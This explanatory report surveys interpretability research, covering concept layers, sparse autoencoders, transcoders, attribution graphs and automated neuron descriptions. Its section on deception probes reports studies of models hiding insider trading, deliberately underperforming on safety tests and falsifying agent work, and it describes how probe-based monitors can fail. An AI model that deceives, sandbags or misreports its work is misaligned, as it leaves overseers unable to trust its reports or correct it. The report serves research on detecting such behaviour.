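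Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. This comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A fairer comparison used smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude from it that the layer reduces performance only slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. However, the layer made up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models, which distorts their results.

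In a test with a model of about 1.5 billion weights, removing the remainder lowered accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a passage from about 0.36 to 0.31, when guessing gives 0.25. The researchers therefore kept the remainder, even though removing it would have made every prediction go through the concepts.

### Probes for deception

Auditors would like a probe that detects when a model is lying. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained several such probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They used three kinds of training data:

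- The model repeats true facts after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
- A character in a short role-play has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- The model answers the single question "Are you being deceptive?" with "Yes" or "No".

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they then tested the probes in new settings, including a model hiding insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Linear probes trained by logistic regression, the method with the formula above, were the best at distinguishing deceptive responses from unrelated text.

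A common score for such probes is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated one of the experiments on role-play data and matched the original results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7 per cent of the deceptive responses at a threshold with 1 per cent false alarms.

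The probes did much worse in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a follow-up by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026). The team collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half were given in the role of one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The other half were correct answers to the same questions, given in the model's usual role as an assistant. A probe could separate the two groups by recognising the prompt that assigns the role, so a second test placed both answers to each question after the character's prompt.

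Three further tests separated truth from things that often accompany it. In one, earlier examples made the correct answer unlikely. In another, it contradicted a belief of the character the model was playing. In the last, it broke an instruction. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]". The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

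| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Unlikely answer | Contradicts belief | Breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Single question | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes seemed to work well when the prompts differed. When the prompts were the same, the probe trained on instructions did worse than chance. In the last test, it ranked the wrong answer as more truthful in 83 per cent of pairs, apparently because it had learned to detect disobedience. Other groups' published probes scored 0.14 or less on that test.

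Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role, but they acknowledge that playing a flat-earther is not a clear case of deception. A probe for the intention to mislead could reasonably fail to flag it. But this doesn't explain the result of the bracket test, where neither answer is meant to mislead anyone, so a probe that detected only deception should score about 0.5.

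The new probe learned from simple facts, including cases where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that it could distinguish truth from obedience. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed its training to separate truth from these correlated properties. They expect that other correlated properties remain. On another model, Gemma 4, a different group's probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

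A probe can therefore be an accurate detector but a poor explanation. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie in the experiment followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The probe may have learned to recognise the game instead of the lying. If so, it would stay accurate as long as lies always came with the game, but it could miss a lie told in reply to a plain question. Even a small change of wording can matter. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier findings that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative, for example from "The sky is green" to "The sky is not blue".

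Accurate detectors are useful even when nobody can explain them, partly because they need little computing power. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports that a probe for high-stakes conversations performed about as well as language models trained as monitors, while using up to a million times less computing power. But a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the limit was 1 per cent.

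The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what the agents had done. So the probe could detect signs of falsification in the records, but it couldn't show what Gemini represented while falsifying its work.

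## What do sparse dictionaries keep and what do they drop?

To train a probe, an analyst must choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations, and people try to name the entries afterwards. Researchers have trained such dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Explanations based on these dictionaries can lose precision because the dictionary does not fully reconstruct the activations and because its entries may not be the units in which the network computes.

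### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation *h* and produces a copy *ĥ*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations:

*z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)*
*ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec*

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* plus a constant.
2. The function *σ* turns most of the scores into zeros. The few entries that remain are active, and *z* lists their values.
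3. The decoder holds one direction for each entry. It multiplies each direction by the entry's value and adds up the results, plus a constant.

The dictionary is much larger than the activation. A typical one for the language model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 entries for activations of 2,304 numbers. In the original design, training minimises

*loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of active entries low, and the constant *λ* sets its weight.

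The earlier example with four words shows what the penalty does. Suppose that every direction has length 1, that *λ* is 0.2, and that the dictionary contains "noun", "singular" and a combined entry, "singular noun", which points the same way as the activation for "cat", (1.4, −0.2). The SAE can rebuild "cat" in several ways:

| Active entries | Values | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
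| "noun" and "singular" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "noun" and "singular" | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| "singular noun" | 1.41 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| "singular noun" | 1.31 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Most people would prefer one entry for each fact, but training produces a combined entry because using a single entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The combined entry's value is slightly too small.

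*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if the directions are perpendicular, a direction of strength *a* comes back with strength max(*a* − *λ*/2, 0). With *λ* = 0.2, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and anything weaker than 0.1 disappears. Gao and colleagues avoided this shrinkage with TopK, a design that has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest scores. A weak signal still disappears under TopK if *k* others are stronger.

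Neither version rewards readability. Researchers hope that a short list of active entries will also be readable, but Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly from a single entry and reveal nothing about the activation's structure.

### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

The GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier, which left the model only as good as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, had 16 million entries and replaced the activations of only one layer. Larger dictionaries do better, but the gains shrink. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report these figures for one layer of GPT-2:

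| Entries | Active at once | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | 97.5% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The first eightfold increase in dictionary size reduced the error by 1.09, and a further sixteenfold increase reduced it by only 0.49. Gao and colleagues found that their own curves fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that no increase in dictionary size would remove. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

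But most of the error looks systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict it from the original activation with a linear formula. The formula explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance in the error's size, and between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error itself. They checked that shrinkage was not the main reason, since a dictionary that shrank every activation by a tenth would have a perfectly predictable error. The dictionaries seem to mostly miss some large groups of directions. Large dictionaries also do badly on the same passages of text as small ones.

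The unpredictable part of the error is harder to remove. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active entries was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on this part alone, and these gave worse reconstructions and less readable entries than dictionaries trained on the predictable part. Yet the unpredictable error damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so an analyst can't ignore it. Choosing the active entries with a slower, more careful method barely reduced it, while using the output of dictionaries from earlier layers reduced it more.

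Some of the loss comes from the design of the dictionaries, and researchers are still reducing it. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) changes the function *σ*. This lowered the error of 47 of 51 existing dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160m and raised it for one, with almost the same number of active entries. A recent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with 160 active entries explained about 85 per cent of the variance in a middle layer.

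### Entries that split and entries with holes

A dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still divide it in the wrong places. When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad entry often splits into narrower ones. For example, "mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with one entry for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. They don't consider this a serious problem, because both entries are easy to find and an analyst can combine them.

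They were more worried by a related effect that they call absorption. Gemma-2-2B can name a word's first letter, and one of its dictionaries has an entry that seems to mean "starts with S". This entry is active on most such words but not on "short". An entry for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" entry is about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as the main entry but about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly the same amount. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, deleting the entry no longer had a significant effect.

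This happens because every input with "short" also starts with S, so one combined entry can replace two, the same saving as in the table for "cat". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the entry for the common feature did not activate if the rarer feature was present. The reconstruction was still perfect, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem.

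Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and those with fewer active entries. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main entry is completely inactive and a single other entry activates in its place. No dictionary entry identified first letters as well as a plain linear probe did. An entry for deception could similarly fail to activate in some cases of deception, and a person who inspected only the examples that activate it would never see those failures.

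Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might even help researchers work out which concepts include which others, because an absorbing entry's direction contains more than the encoder detects. Another possible remedy is a dictionary with several levels, where general and specific entries coexist. Several groups have proposed nested "Matryoshka" dictionaries for this purpose.

### No single list of features

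If a network has a definite list of features, dictionaries of different sizes should converge on it. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, and found that small dictionaries are incomplete. An entry that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction carries information the smaller one lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's error was noticeably higher wherever that phrase occurred.

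Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because many of their entries combine several concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square using "blue" and "square", but one with nine can give every combination its own entry, so only one entry needs to be active at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second SAE split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

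This second dictionary explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions it was rebuilding. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts therefore give some information about the whole entry, but some of the unexplained variance may be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a network has any complete list of indivisible features. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

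Even dictionaries of the same size can have different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries on Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They paired the entries to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 42 per cent of entries were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each had no match in any of the other eight.

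The unmatched entries had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An analyst who trains only one dictionary is therefore likely to miss features that would appear in another run. Agreement between runs depends partly on the dictionary's design, and was higher with the original penalty than with TopK. Earlier studies of small dictionaries with that penalty on GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of entries matched.

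In reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) reported that, across many models and dictionaries, the entries that reappear account for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they can capture structure that does reappear. For example, some rare features might occupy a plane inside the activations. One dictionary might cover the plane with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. Naming single entries would then give an arbitrary answer, but studying the whole plane would not, because both dictionaries cover the same one.

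Anthropic's interpretability team also takes the practical view. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as valuable for studying safety-related behaviour, but says that many entries are "boring" and that even a short conversation activates thousands of entries. The team tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the dictionary. When a language model compared the two kinds of entries, it chose the averaged ones as the better description of the turn in 77 per cent of cases. But averaging lost detail. The model picked the right turn from ten 74 per cent of the time using averaged entries, compared with 95 per cent using single-token entries, because those often record specific phrases.

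### Readable entries from random networks

Readable entries might seem to be evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They compared five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights:

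- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers
- the model with random weights everywhere except where it converts tokens to numbers and back
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with random noise in place of each token

A language model described a sample of entries from each dictionary and then used the descriptions to predict where the entries were active. In the largest model, the prediction scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, and only the version fed noise scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. So a high average score does not show that an SAE has found learned features.

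This is probably because text itself is full of simple regularities, such as whether a particular word occurs, and a random network may preserve them well enough for an SAE to find. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. Entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained model, but not in those of the random networks. The team stresses that SAEs may well capture more in trained models, and that the problem is the averages people use to judge SAEs. They cite an earlier study of chess models, which found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

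Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the test around by keeping the network and making the dictionary partly random. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only a limited distance from them. The figures on Gemma-2-2B were close:

| Measure | Partly random dictionary | Fully trained dictionary |
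|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of entries | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the version with limited movement were not entirely random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component of up to 0.6 of its length. That may be enough to pick up a real pattern. But the result still shows that severely restricting what the dictionary can learn barely changes its scores on these measures.

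Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 features out of 3,200. An SAE can therefore find the true features under ideal conditions, but we can't tell from its reconstruction score whether it has.

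### Tracing a computation through a substitute

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another, so researchers use transcoders to study this. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe it as a wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once. Its features can replace the block's neurons, so an analyst can trace one feature's influence on another without working through the thousands of neurons between them.

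*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, extended this to a whole model. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5 per cent. When the researchers replaced all the smaller model's MLP blocks with transcoder features, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

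They therefore make a closer substitute for each prompt they study. They measure the transcoder's errors on that prompt, add them back, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The substitute's output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections, much as the remainder made Steerling's sum exact. An attribution graph shows the calculation inside this substitute. Its nodes are the tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to another.

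Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so their share of the graph measures what is missing. In one example from the 18-layer model, the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back through features to the prompt, and the rest began in error nodes. The graphs are also too large to read, with up to millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them. In another example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered the score to 0.58.

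### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies these graphs to the earlier Dallas example, where Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

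The researchers looked at the text that activates each feature and sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", the word "capital" leads to "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "say Austin", which suggests that the model uses the two-step route and a memorised one together.

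They then tested the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. Finally, they made the swap described earlier, replacing the "Texas" features with the "California" features from the matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

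Since the answer came from Claude itself, the swap shows that the original model contains directions that influence which state's capital it names. It is also good evidence for an intermediate step, because a model that used only a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". But the transcoder supplied the directions, people chose and named the groups, and everything the graph shows between those groups describes the substitute model. The swap also doesn't show how much the memorised link contributes to the normal answer. The tests pushed features to negative multiples of their usual values, so the earlier concern about unnatural states applies here too.

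Some checks on intermediate features are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the substitute with the original more generally by making the same change in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The substitute can also leave out steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer version merged these steps into a much shorter path. If the original model does go back and forth like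 this, the simpler graph misrepresents how it works.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features.

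The failures often have an identifiable cause. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it knew which answer was right, because that step depends on attention, which the method reproduces without explaining. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capital letters, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. Splitting is another cause. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so the label "say 'during'" would be too broad for any single feature.

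Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for arithmetic features completely, which is rarely possible, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From examples in ordinary text, they had labelled one feature as meaning that a sum ends in 5, but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The label fits 36 + 59 but wrongly predicts that the feature will respond to 32 + 53. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be worse for features connected with refusing requests, where no one can list every case.

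## How well do written descriptions predict what neurons and features do?

A dictionary can have 30 million features, far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels, usually as a phrase or a sentence. The same method works on neurons. A good description should let a reader who has never seen the unit predict when it will respond. For several years most descriptions failed this test badly, but in late 2026 several groups reported much better results. Those results were for neurons rather than dictionary features.

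### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** A language model receives the description and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation at each token.
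3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Here is an invented neuron with three candidate descriptions:

| | She | flew | to | Paris | on | Monday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| "names of cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.29 |
| "names of cities and days" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.93 |

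For "names of cities", the real activations have a mean of 2 and the predictions a mean of 1. The products of their deviations from these means at each token add up to 36. The squared deviations add up to 56 and 30, so the correlation is 36 / √(56 × 30) ≈ 0.88. The description scores high even though it misses one of the neuron's two responses, because it predicts the stronger one. Scale doesn't affect the score, so predicting 60 instead of 6 would give the same correlation.

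Most real descriptions scored much lower. In its summary, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. In their university course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 and note that scores fell as the explained model grew. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its description, or when a stronger model wrote it, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

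A low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have missed a good description, the simulator may have applied a good one badly, or the neuron may have no short description. The score alone doesn't show which cause applies, so the 2023 results left open whether the neurons themselves were hard to describe. Other researchers soon applied the approach to dictionary features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) described features from several models and proposed more ways to score the descriptions.

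### One unit, several meanings

A description depends on which texts someone searched for strong activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined BERT, an early language model, using four collections of text. In Quora questions, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked what songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences reported events and began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. An analyst who had only one of these collections would have arrived at a clear description and had no reason to doubt it.

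Unit 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a unit or were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the lists of strongly activating sentences, compared with 14 per cent of the random lists. Across the four collections, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in one country may all be fishing ports and those in another may all be ski resorts, even though "north" has nothing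 to do with fishing or skiing.

Random directions looked as meaningful as single units, with patterns in 82 per cent of their lists. This counts less against neurons than it might, because the units were positions in BERT's final activation rather than neurons inside an MLP block, and there was little reason to expect single positions to carry a meaning of their own. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some consistent meanings. For 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a unit and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the unit's activation rose.

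They advise checking every interpretation on several collections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) also recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, since many methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs that a dead salmon was responding to photographs of people.

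### Good scores, poor predictions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 OpenAI descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each description, they built one set of sentences with words that the description covers and another with words that had activated the neuron in a large body of text. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the words that their descriptions covered (precision), and the descriptions covered 50 per cent of the words that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

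The original scores did not predict which descriptions would do well on the new measure. The correlation between the two was −0.1, but the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. Each score used ten passages, five with very strong activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the error only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that none of the five will, and the description will then get a perfect score although half of what it covers is wrong.

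They also tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their descriptions suggest. For example, while the model completes "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replace the values of its "year" neurons with the values from "The year after 2000 is". If the descriptions are right, the answer should change to 2001. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than randomly chosen ones in tests with verbs, times and places, and only somewhat better in tests with numbers.

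Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words did much better than either group, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the descriptions failed to identify them. Even these sets contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. If the network spreads a fact over many neurons, a neuron can therefore fail such a test even when its description is accurate.

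Part of the problem is vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the OpenAI descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues consider a restricted kind of English with fixed meanings, but point out that readers would need training to understand it, in which case a programming language might work better. Everyday words can still be precise. Testing the neuron above on "Thursday" would have shown that "the word 'Wednesday'" was a more precise description than "days of the week".

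A description can also be vague because it covers several patterns in one phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's activations into separate patterns, describes each one, and revises the descriptions by comparing them with the activations. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most closely tied to one concept also respond to others, but each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap. If so, a good description would have to give the range as well as the concept.

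### What activates a unit and what it does

As with the two-number layer, we can know when a unit is active without knowing what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that was active on text about competition in business. Amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

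They tested descriptions in two ways:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average.
- **Output test.** The researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and then do the same with two random units. A language model has to pick the text that matches the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

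They also generated descriptions from a unit's effects. Multiplying the direction that a unit adds to the residual stream by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A language model then summarises the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For the "war" feature, the tokens would be about war even though the activating text is about business.

Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test than those based on output tokens, but worse on the output test, often by wide margins. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6 per cent of descriptions based on activating text passed the input test, compared with 71.2 per cent of those based on output tokens. Choosing the best of several candidate descriptions by simulation score raised the first figure to 89.8 per cent, but the chosen descriptions still did worse on the output test than the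 output-based ones. A higher simulation score therefore does not indicate that a description captures how the unit affects the model's output.

Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. But the judge matched descriptions of MLP units to their effects only 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy and suggest that MLP units are harder to amplify because each layer changes the stream only gradually.

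They then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 dictionary features:

| How the two descriptions relate | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They say much the same | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

Looking at outputs also helps with "dead" features, which never become active in the texts that researchers search. These made up as much as 29 per cent of some dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-based descriptions and tokens to write prompts for 1,850 dead features. The prompts activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP blocks. But the method can describe a feature only through tokens, so it would struggle with features that track position in a line, like those behind Claude's line breaks, which don't correspond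 to particular words.

### The case for going back to neurons

Researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries partly because descriptions of neurons were poor. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this move was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce much of the evidence he now rejects. He started the OpenAI project, which found 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition.

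That circuit was in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He attributes the confusing neurons in the network's last layers to problems in its design. In a network with a more modern design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

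He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest ones stood for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the smallest ones should then have been the hardest to interpret.

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern during training and then extends it to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Neurons in this kind of model can take positive or negative values, and each side of a neuron's range is called a pole. In an early check of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent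 of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

If Cammarata is right, the things a neuron responds to are connected, and an analyst who knows one of them has some idea where to look for the rest. But a short label can still be inaccurate, since nobody who read the label "iy" would predict a response to "do it yourself". The idea also needs a strict test, because a person with some imagination can connect almost any two things. Cammarata's evidence is stronger in the cases where he watched the offshoots appear one by one during training.

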